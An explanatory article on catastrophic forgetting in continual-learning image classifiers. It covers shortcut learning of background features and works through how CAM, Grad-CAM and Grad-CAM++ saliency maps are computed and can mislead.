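# Shortcut Learning in Continual Learners and the Evidence of Saliency Maps

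## Background: learning classes in sequence, and forgetting them

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to the data of earlier tasks. A neural network usually loses much of its accuracy on old tasks while it learns a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Since 2023 some researchers have proposed that part of this loss in image classifiers begins when the network learns features of the background behind an object instead of features of the object. Their evidence is largely saliency maps, which show how important each region of an image supposedly is to one of the network's class scores.

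Forgetting is a much older subject. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their examples, so forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. Companies mostly avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on all their data, at great expense.

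### The parts of an image classifier

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large where the filter's pattern occurs and near zero elsewhere. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they can detect patterns more complex than an edge or a patch of colour. Their feature maps usually have lower resolution.

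Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer at row $i$ and column $j$, and let each map have $N$ cells. Average pooling replaces every map by its mean:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

These means together form the feature vector of the image. A linear layer then computes one score for each class $c$, with a weight $w_{c,k}$ for every feature and a constant $b_c$:

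$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, z_k + b_c$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest score (many papers call these scores logits). In training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is large when the correct class has a low probability, and each training step shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Because the score is a sum, each feature makes a separate contribution, $w_{c,k} z_k$. *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in its analysis. Pooling also discards position, so a cell of the feature map that lies over the sky counts exactly as much as one that lies over a wing.

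### Ten classes in five tasks

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Split CIFAR-10 divides it into five tasks of two classes, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images per task. In the dataset's class order, the pairs are airplane and automobile, bird and cat, deer and dog, frog and horse, and ship and truck. The network trains on the pairs one after another.

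*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) shows how severe the forgetting is. A network trained on all ten classes together reached 92.2% accuracy. The same network, trained on the five tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, reached 19.6%. A network would score about the same if it got the last two classes right nearly every time and the other eight always wrong.

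Buzzega and colleagues went through the images of each task 50 times. In online continual learning, each training example arrives once in a stream, and the learner can reuse it only if it has stored it. Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning* started much of the discussion of backgrounds, fed their networks ten new images at a time, for 1,000 training steps per task. After a single pass, a network may do poorly on airplanes because it forgot them or because it never had enough training on them. Buzzega and colleagues chose 50 passes to separate these two causes.

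How a model is tested matters as much as the stream of tasks it learns from. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model must choose among all classes seen so far without being told which task a picture comes from. After the fifth task of Split CIFAR-10, it must choose among ten classes. In the easier task-incremental version, the model is told the task, so for a picture from the first task it only has to choose between airplane and automobile. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a task had only one class, naming the task would give the model the answer.

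Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, list four causes of forgetting in this setting. As the network learns new classes, the weights that mattered for old ones drift, and the activations of its layers drift with them. The network also never trains on airplanes and birds together, so it may not learn the features that distinguish them. Finally, scores from different tasks are not on a common scale, which usually biases predictions towards the newest classes. None of the four causes involves backgrounds, and any claim that backgrounds cause forgetting has to be weighed against them.

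### Experience replay

The commonest remedy is to keep a few old examples and go on training on them. Experience replay (ER) does this in the plainest way. At every step it takes a small batch $B_t$ from the stream and a second batch $B_M$ at random from a store of old examples, the memory buffer, and lowers the average loss over both:

$$L_{ER} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B_t \cup B_M}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

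Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Many implementations fill the buffer by reservoir sampling. After $n$ examples, each has the same chance of being in the buffer, equal to the buffer size divided by $n$.

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) found that ER outperformed more elaborate methods on four benchmarks when models trained in a single pass over the data. Even one stored example per class raised accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points over training without a buffer. However, the models were given the task during testing, so the results are limited evidence of how well they can choose among all classes. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, still describes ER as a strong baseline for the online setting.

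The bias towards new classes persists even with replay. Lin, Feng and Lee (2026), in *DLER*, used ER to train a network on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The network learned the classes in ten tasks of ten, with 1,000 stored images for replay. After the last task, it correctly classified 50.5% of the test images from the last ten classes and 11.7% of those from the earlier ninety.

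### Measuring what is left

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. Average accuracy after the last task $T$ is the mean over all tasks:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

Forgetting of one task is its best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy. Average forgetting is the mean of this drop over all tasks but the last, which the model has had no time to forget:

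$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i<T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

An invented table for three tasks shows how the two work:

| Accuracy (%) | on task 1 | on task 2 | on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after task 1 | 95 | | |
| after task 2 | 60 | 90 | |
| after task 3 | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (40 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 60%. Accuracy on task 1 fell from 95% to 40%, a drop of 55 points, and on task 2 from 90% to 50%, a drop of 40, so average forgetting is (55 + 40) / 2 = 47.5 points. The formula uses the best earlier value, not the first, because training on a later task sometimes improves accuracy on an earlier one before that accuracy falls.

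In class-incremental tests, measured forgetting can rise even if the model loses nothing, because old tasks get harder as classes accumulate. Masana and colleagues therefore preferred average accuracy as their main measure. On Split CIFAR-10, for example, a model that guesses at random gets 50% accuracy on the first task when there are two classes to choose from and 10% when there are ten, which counts as 40 points of forgetting. Measured forgetting can also be misleadingly low, because a model that never learned a task has little accuracy to lose on it. Wei and colleagues note this about some of the low forgetting scores in their own comparison.

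### Stability and plasticity

A model is stable if it keeps its old knowledge and plastic if it learns new things easily. Improving one tends to worsen the other because both depend on the same weights. Average accuracy cannot distinguish poor stability from poor plasticity. In an extreme example from van de Ven and colleagues, a model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as a model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

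Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) shows the trade-off in its purest form. It stores no images. After each task it estimates for every weight $\theta_i$ an importance $F_i$, roughly how strongly a small change in that weight would change the network's output probabilities, and adds a penalty to the loss on the next task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

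The $\theta_i^*$ are the old values of the weights. A large $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to these values, which limits how much the network can learn, while a small $\lambda$ allows it to forget old tasks. Penalties of this kind often do poorly in class-incremental tests, because keeping old weights doesn't teach the network to tell old classes from new ones.

Getting both right may still not be enough. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split datasets at random into four chunks, so no later chunk introduced new classes, and saved a copy of the network after training on each. They then trained a new linear layer on the combined features of all four copies. This ensemble cannot have forgotten anything, yet it performed worse than a network trained at each stage on all the data so far. The researchers argue that a network trained on only one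 part of the data learns features that are just good enough for that part, and retaining those features perfectly does not improve them. Replay seems to help somewhat by mixing old and new images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a buffer with 30% of the earlier data closed about half the gap, but one with 3% did not reliably match even the ensemble. The argument is by elimination, and four frozen copies only approximate a single network that never forgets. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that performance depends on which features a network learns early, separately from how well it retains them.

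### The methods that recur

Five methods come up often in work on backgrounds and forgetting. The figures are from Wei and colleagues, who trained on Split CIFAR-10 in a single pass with 100 stored images, or ten per class by the end. They did not test EWC.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy (%) | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Replays stored images with their labels | 19.4 | 64.7 |
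| DER++ | Also stores the class scores the network once gave, and penalises departures from them | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| DVC | Replays images and trains for consistent features across two altered views of each | 35.2 | 40.2 |
| OCM | Replays images and trains the features to retain as much information as possible | 47.5 | 35.5 |
| EWC | Stores no images and penalises changes to important weights | – | – |

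The ideas in the second column explain only part of the difference in accuracy between the rows. OCM also trains on rotated copies of the images, and when Wei and colleagues trained ER with the same rotations, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 30.1%.

The ranking of methods also varies. On Split CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, Lin and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy for ER (17.6%) and DER++ (17.2%), and 25.1% for their new method. In the same comparison, a network trained with a single pass through the shuffled images reached only 17.3%, even though it had no sequence of tasks and so nothing to forget. Low accuracy in the online setting is therefore partly due to too little training.

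### Airplanes, cats, birds and deer

Wei and colleagues introduce their account of forgetting with an imagined network that has to separate airplanes in the sky from cats on grass. One of its feature maps has high values on blue patches, and another has high values on green ones. A typical airplane photograph has a mean of 0.8 on the blue map and 0.1 on the green map, and these values are reversed for a typical cat photograph. If the airplane score equals the blue mean and the cat score equals the green mean, the network classifies every photograph correctly.

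The second task adds birds, photographed against the sky, and deer, photographed on grass. Training raises the weight from the blue map to the bird score, say to 1.5. The old airplane photograph still scores 0.8 for airplane, but it now scores 1.2 for bird, so the network classifies it as a bird. The formula above counts this as forgetting, although the network never learned what an airplane looks like. Its accuracy on the first task could not have revealed this, since a network with features for wings and whiskers would also have scored 100%.

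## What a shortcut is, and when a correct answer has the wrong reason

The imagined network that tells airplanes from cats by background colour makes no mistakes on its first task. Calling its rule a shortcut still implies that something is wrong with it, and researchers differ on what that is. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 papers by their reasons for treating a correlation as spurious. In 126 the reason was that the correlation does not hold in new data, in 104 that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 12 used the statistical definition, by which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

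### Rules that work until the test changes

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on ordinary test images but fails under changed conditions. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned to go by location.

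A shortcut passes a standard test, unlike an overfitted rule, which fits the training pictures but fails on ordinary test pictures. To find a shortcut, someone has to decide which changes the rule should still work under, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang go further, arguing that no rule works under every possible change, so every correlation is spurious unless one says which changes matter, and papers rarely do.

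The design of the network also limits which shortcuts it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network and note that a convolutional one could not have used location in this way. A convolutional network can still use the sky, which often fills more of the image than the airplane does.

### Core and spurious features

Another definition divides the image $x$ into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. In the version that Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, core features are equally common within each class $y$ in training and testing, and spurious features are not:

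$$P_{train}(x^c \mid y) = P_{test}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{train}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{test}(x^s \mid y)$$

If the training photographs show cows on grass and the test photographs show them on beaches, the shape of the cow is a core feature and the grass is a spurious one. This definition works well when researchers deliberately create the change between training and test data. For example, Barsbey and colleagues made location match the label in 90% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures in their own version of stars and moons.

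Under this definition, the sky is, oddly, a core feature of airplanes in Split CIFAR-10, because the test photographs of airplanes come from the same collection as the training photographs and presumably show sky equally often. But the probability that a photograph with sky shows an airplane changes when birds are added. Suppose that all classes are equally common, and that 80% of airplane photographs and 10% of automobile photographs show sky. In the first task, a photograph with sky shows an airplane with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the second task adds birds and cats, and 80% of the bird photographs and 10% of the cat photographs show sky, the probability drops to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1), or 44%, although the airplane photographs are the same as before.

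The definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, fits this case no better, because it requires that a spurious attribute not predict the label. Even with four classes, sky raises the probability of an airplane from 25% to 44%, so the definition, taken literally, excludes sky.

### A definition by activation

Kim and colleagues wrote their definition for continual learning. Let $f_s(x)$ be the value of feature $s$ on image $x$, and let $\mathcal{X}$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$ be the distributions of images the network has and has not yet seen. The feature is a shortcut if its average strength reaches a threshold $\rho$ on the seen images and a threshold $\epsilon$ on the unseen ones:

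$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[|f_s(x)|\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim\tilde{\mathcal{X}}}\big[|f_s(\tilde{x})|\big] \ge \epsilon$$

A feature map is a non-shortcut if it reaches $\rho$ on the seen images but stays below $\epsilon$ on the unseen ones. The blue feature map from the earlier example had a mean of 0.8 on airplanes and 0.1 on cats, which averages to 0.45. Birds and deer would give about the same average. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the blue map is a shortcut. If the second task had contained frogs and horses, with an average of 0.1, the same map would be a non-shortcut.

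This definition captures the danger that old and new classes will share a feature, but it leaves out the labels. A map that responds to any edge is active on nearly all images, so it counts as a shortcut even though it favours no class. A wheel map learned from automobiles in the first task and reusable for trucks in the last also counts, although such reuse should make later tasks easier. Conversely, if no later class appears against the sky, the sky is a non-shortcut even for a network that misclassifies every airplane on a runway. The definition covers much more than backgrounds, which matters because Kim and colleagues use it to argue that shortcuts cause forgetting.

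### Why networks learn the easy feature first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows an extreme form of it in artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. A feature's complexity is the number of pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to make the best use of that feature alone. Randomising the simple feature reduced the trained networks to guessing, while randomising all the complex features together did not lower their scores. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

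Simple features are harder to identify in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Barsbey and colleagues add that there is no standard definition of an easy feature. This invites a circular argument, in which a background counts as simple because the network learned it. A patch of blue is probably simpler than a wing, but grass is less obviously simpler than fur. The bias is also not always harmful. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers have often credited it with helping networks generalise.

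LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out how a simple feature can hinder the learning of a complex one. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal. Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label in most examples and differs from it in the remaining fraction $\lambda$. A network can therefore get most examples right by copying $x_3$, but it needs the product $x_1 x_2$ to get them all right.

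They proved that a two-layer network learns $x_3$ first, and exponentially fast. After that, the examples where $x_3$ gives the right answer have little left to teach the network. How strongly an example changes the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}$$

where the margin $\gamma$ is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. This factor is 0.5 for an example on which the network is undecided ($\gamma = 0$), and 0.007 for one that it gets right with a margin of 5. If exceptions are rare enough, almost nothing then pushes the network to learn the product. The proof shows that it gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong, even after roughly as much data as it would need to learn the product if $x_3$ were absent. In simulations with more exceptions, some neurons did begin to pick up the product around step 500, but the network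 also kept the shortcut.

Every batch in this model consists of new examples, as in online continual learning. If the simulation had stopped well before step 500, the model would have learned little besides the shortcut, which is a reason to expect that a short single pass makes shortcut learning worse. Wei and colleagues consider shortcut learning especially serious in online continual learning. Kim and colleagues' reasons are that networks learn easy features early and that scarce data amplifies shortcuts, and they cite work from outside continual learning for both. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary image recognition, where shortcuts can dominate the activation maps of classes with few training images.

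All this makes the claim plausible, but testing it directly would mean training the same network on the same tasks for one pass and for fifty, then comparing how much it relies on the background. More passes would not necessarily reduce that reliance. If every airplane in the training set has sky behind it, training the network on the same photographs again does not push it to use the wings instead. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, also made networks less dependent on spurious features. They attribute this to training images that break the correlation and that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so a larger learning rate also needs some of these exceptions in the data to help.

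### Features that new classes turn into shortcuts

Wei et al. and Kim et al. each presented their paper as the first on shortcuts in online continual learning, though earlier papers had discussed the wider problem. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) used the example of birds in the sky, and *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) described what is specific to learning in sequence.

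Lesort imagines a task in which all cars are red and all bikes are white. If the test set contains cars and bikes of every colour, colour is an ordinary spurious feature. But if later tasks add the other colours, so that the training data as a whole match the test data, Lesort calls colour a local spurious feature. It is then misleading only because the network has not yet seen the later tasks.

To define this, let $c(D,z,y)$ be the correlation in dataset $D$ between the presence of feature $z$ and the class $y$. A feature is locally spurious for $y$ if it singles out that class within task $T_t$ but not within the whole sequence $C$:

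$$c(T_t,z,y) \gg c(T_t,z,y') \quad\text{for every other class } y' \text{ in the task}$$

$$c(C,z,y) \not\gg c(C,z,y'') \quad\text{for at least one other class } y'' \text{ in the sequence}$$

Sky fits the definition, with airplane as $y$ and bird as $y''$. The definition takes account of labels, unlike that of Kim and colleagues, and depends on which classes there are, unlike the split into core and spurious features. But nobody can apply it during the first task, because the second line refers to classes that may not have arrived. If the sequence ended after airplanes and automobiles, sky would be a good feature.

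This makes it risky to protect everything a network has learned. Lesort points out that methods such as EWC also protect the weights that carry a spurious feature, which makes the mistake harder to correct. *InfoCL* (2023), a paper on text classification, argues that a network also discards information that is useless for the current task but crucial for later ones. In experiments with artificial scenes, *Where is the Truth?* (2024) found cases where a model learns the true rule when it trains on all tasks together but not when it trains on them in sequence, which the paper calls "insidious continual confounding".

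Lesort also tested whether accuracy can fall without any loss of what the network has learned. He froze the weights of pretrained networks and split each of four datasets, including CIFAR-10, into five tasks. For each task, he trained a linear layer to distinguish only that task's classes, then froze it. Accuracy was much higher when predictions were limited to one task's classes than when they could come from any task. To estimate how much of the gap came from having more classes to choose from, Lesort used a classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, and its accuracy dropped significantly less. Correcting for differences in scale between the layers barely helped. Lesort concluded that the layers relied on features that separate classes only within a task.

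This is close to one of the causes that Masana and colleagues list, the lack of joint training on old and new classes. The explanation is general, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the features involved lie in the background. Replay addresses the problem directly because it puts stored airplanes and new birds in the same training step. Lesort calls replay an excellent solution, but one that needs more computation as tasks accumulate.

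### Sky, legs, anglers and the previous label

Sky is useful evidence for an airplane because airplanes fly, so the association is more than an accident of one dataset. As Geirhos and colleagues note, people also recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but missing context reduces their accuracy much less than a network's. Bell and Wang give an example from nature of a useful correlation that is not causal. The height of the tides predicts how bright the night will be, because both depend on the moon. Similarly, a classifier for ordinary holiday photographs would probably lose accuracy if it ignored the sky. The sky becomes a problem when it contributes so much to the score that the classifier labels an airplane on a runway as an automobile.

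Kim and colleagues count a dog's legs as a shortcut. A network might use them to tell dogs from birds and then fail when other four-legged animals arrive. Because the legs are part of the dog, a network can rely on a shortcut while using only the object. Texture can also be a shortcut, as in Geirhos and colleagues' picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Some cues cover both the object and the background. Lee and colleagues made one by turning most training images of certain classes grey and leaving most images of the other classes in colour.

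A second object that appears with the labelled one is harder to judge. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has classes for tench and scuba diver but none for angler or person, so the photograph's only label is "tench". If every tench in the training data came with an angler, the network could not learn from the labels which of the two they referred to. In continual learning, a later task may add the missing class. Some researchers call flowers spurious because they often appear in photographs of insects, but flowers might later be a class themselves. Lesort therefore separates spurious features that are mere noise from those needed to recognise other classes, since a network that ignored the latter would do worse on those classes.

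Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found a cue outside the image: the labels that came just before it. They examined online accuracy, which measures how well a model classifies each incoming image before training on it. One of their streams consists of landmark photographs from 10,788 classes in chronological order. A "blind" classifier that ignored the photographs and repeated the previous label was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. Presumably people often upload several photographs of the same landmark in a row. In a second stream, where the classes are the places where the photographs were taken, predicting the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time.

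A network can pick up this pattern by overfitting to the latest images. Hammoud and colleagues demonstrated this by training only the last layer of a pretrained network, using only recent photographs. The network reached 82% online accuracy on the landmarks, but 5% on a test of what it had retained from the whole stream. They proposed instead testing models on images further ahead in the stream, just far enough that the blind classifier does little better than guessing.

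The previous label is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it works in the stream but fails when the images arrive in a different order. It influences the network through the weights, which the latest examples have just changed, and is not present in the pixels, so no saliency map can show it. Split CIFAR-10 has a cruder version of this shortcut. During the last task, every new image shows a ship or a truck, so a network that always gives one of these two answers does well on new images but fails on classes from earlier tasks, such as airplanes.

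### Three claims in one phrase

People often describe a network that recognises airplanes by the sky as right for the wrong reason. This description can mean that the network uses the sky, that the sky is not part of the airplane, or that the sky will stop predicting airplanes. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Cue | Part of the object? | When it stops working | How to check that the network uses it |
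|---|---|---|---|
| Sky behind an airplane | No | On a runway, or once birds arrive | Replace the sky |
| A dog's legs | Yes | Once other four-legged animals arrive | Cover the legs |
| An angler with a tench | No | When someone photographs the fish alone | Remove the angler |
| The previous label | Not in the image | When the order of the images changes | Shuffle the stream |

Whether a network uses the sky to recognize airplanes is a fact about that network, but the usual measures for continual learners do not reveal it. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that these measures do not distinguish success through robust features from success through spurious cues. Whether the sky counts as part of the airplane depends on what the label is meant to cover, and an outline of the object settles it. Whether the sky will fail as a cue depends on future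 photographs and classes, so the answer can change while the network stays the same.

Wei and colleagues make all three claims when they describe solutions "unrelated to objects, which are hard to generalize and easily forgotten". They illustrate this with saliency maps, in which a reader can see whether the bright regions fall on the airplane or on the sky. Whether a bright region means the network used that part of the image depends on how the method computes the map.

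## How a Grad-CAM++ saliency map is computed

Grad-CAM++ came after two related methods, class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM. All three multiply each feature map (also called a channel) of one convolutional layer by a weight for the chosen class, then add the results to make a single saliency map. They differ in how they set the weights, which can affect whether the sky behind an airplane appears bright or dark in the saliency map.

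### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wanted to locate objects with a network that had learned only from class names, never from outlines or boxes. Their method works on networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. The score of such a network is a sum over channels and cells, and the order of the two sums can be swapped:

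$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The part in brackets has one value per cell, and these values form the saliency map:

$$M^{CAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The mean of the map's cells equals the class score, apart from the constant $b_c$. A cell can be negative, which means the features found there lower the score.

On images from the ImageNet challenge, boxes drawn around the bright regions had a localisation error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with full location labels. But many networks of the time had several fully connected layers after the last convolutional one, so there was no single weight $w_{c,k}$ to use. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with average pooling and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

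### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to get the weights without changing the network. The gradient $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score rises when the value in one cell of one channel rises and the rest of that layer stays fixed. Training software computes gradients anyway. Grad-CAM averages them over the cells of each channel and uses the average as the channel's weight:

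$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$$M^{GC}_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, raising one cell of a channel by 1 raises the channel's mean by $1/N$ and the score by $w_{c,k}/N$. The gradient in every cell, and therefore its average, is $w_{c,k}/N$. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map divided by $N$, with the negative cells set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this equivalence and note that the constant factor disappears when software rescales the map for display. In other networks, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current values, so the cells of the map may not add up to the score.

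Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class's score, because they thought negative cells probably belonged to other objects in the picture. When they left it out, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. With the ReLU, however, a region that lowers the score looks the same as a region with no effect. They also proposed a companion map that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

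### Grad-CAM++: a weight for every position

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argued that Grad-CAM's map often misses some of the dogs in a picture of several, and often covers only part of a single object such as a snake. They attributed both problems to averaging gradients over the whole channel, and illustrated this with a hypothetical network that has three channels of 80 cells each. The object activates 15 cells in the first channel, four in the second and two in the third. The gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The two active cells in the third channel therefore almost vanish from the map, although each matters as much as any other active cell.

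This problem doesn't arise when the map comes from the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in average pooling. The gradient at that layer is $w_{c,k}/N$ in every cell, including the inactive ones, so the size of the footprint doesn't affect Grad-CAM's weight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran their main experiments on VGG-16, which ends in fully connected layers. The continual learners of Wei and colleagues are ResNet-18 networks, which end in average pooling.

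Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum, and lets only positive gradients into it:

$$W^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

$$M^{++}_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k W^c_k\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$Y_c$ is a smooth function of the class score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted each channel's weight to reflect features that increase the score, not ones that suppress it. To find the position weights $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$, they began with the equation that holds for CAM, in which the class output is the weighted sum of all channels:

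$$Y_c = \sum_k W^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

They put the formula for $W^c_k$ into this equation, dropped the ReLU, differentiated both sides twice with respect to $A^k_{ij}$, and solved for the position weight:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

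The raw score $s_c$ cannot serve as $Y_c$ here. If only linear and ReLU layers follow the chosen layer, the score is made of straight pieces, its second and third derivatives are zero, and the fraction becomes 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore used $Y_c = e^{s_c}$. With $g = \partial s_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for short, the second derivative is $e^{s_c} g^2$ and the third is $e^{s_c} g^3$. The exponential cancels:

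$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

The second form holds wherever $g$ is not zero, and software sets the position weight to zero elsewhere. This form requires only the ordinary gradient, so Grad-CAM++ takes about as long to compute as Grad-CAM.

### The same formula with average pooling

Take a channel with mean activation $m$ and class weight $w$. The gradient is $w/N$ in every cell and the activations add up to $Nm$, so their product is $wm$, and every cell has the position weight $1/(2+wm)$. Adding up the $N$ cells gives

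$$W^c_k \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \dfrac{w}{2+wm} & \text{if } w > 0\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } w \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The omitted factor $e^{s_c}$ is the same for all channels and has no effect on the rescaled map.

In this kind of network, Grad-CAM++ makes two changes to the channel weights. It reduces a channel's weight more when the channel's contribution to the score, $wm$, is larger. A channel that contributes 0.02 keeps 0.495 of its weight, and one that contributes 6 keeps 0.125. Most contributions are probably small in practice, because the 512 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-18 share the score. Grad-CAM++ also drops every channel with a negative weight, which can be a much larger change.

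### A sky that lowers the score

In a small example network, the last layer has three channels of two by two cells. The top two cells cover sky, and the bottom left cell covers the wing of an airplane. Channels 1 and 3 respond to sky, and channel 2 responds to the wing. For the airplane class, channels 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, and channel 3 has a weight of −1.5.

| | Top left (sky) | Top right (sky) | Bottom left (wing) | Bottom right |
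|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, $w = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, $w = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 3, $w = -1.5$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CAM | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each channel has a mean of 1, so with $b_c = 0$ the airplane score is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Without the two sky channels the score would be 1, so the sky lowers it by 0.5, and the CAM map is negative there. Grad-CAM sets those cells to zero, so the sky appears dark.

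Grad-CAM++ gives channels 1 and 2 the weight 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and channel 3 the weight zero. The sky cells come to 2/3 and the wing cell to 4/3, so the sky appears half as bright as the wing. Someone who sees only this map would conclude that the network recognises the airplane partly by the sky, when the sky actually lowers the airplane score.

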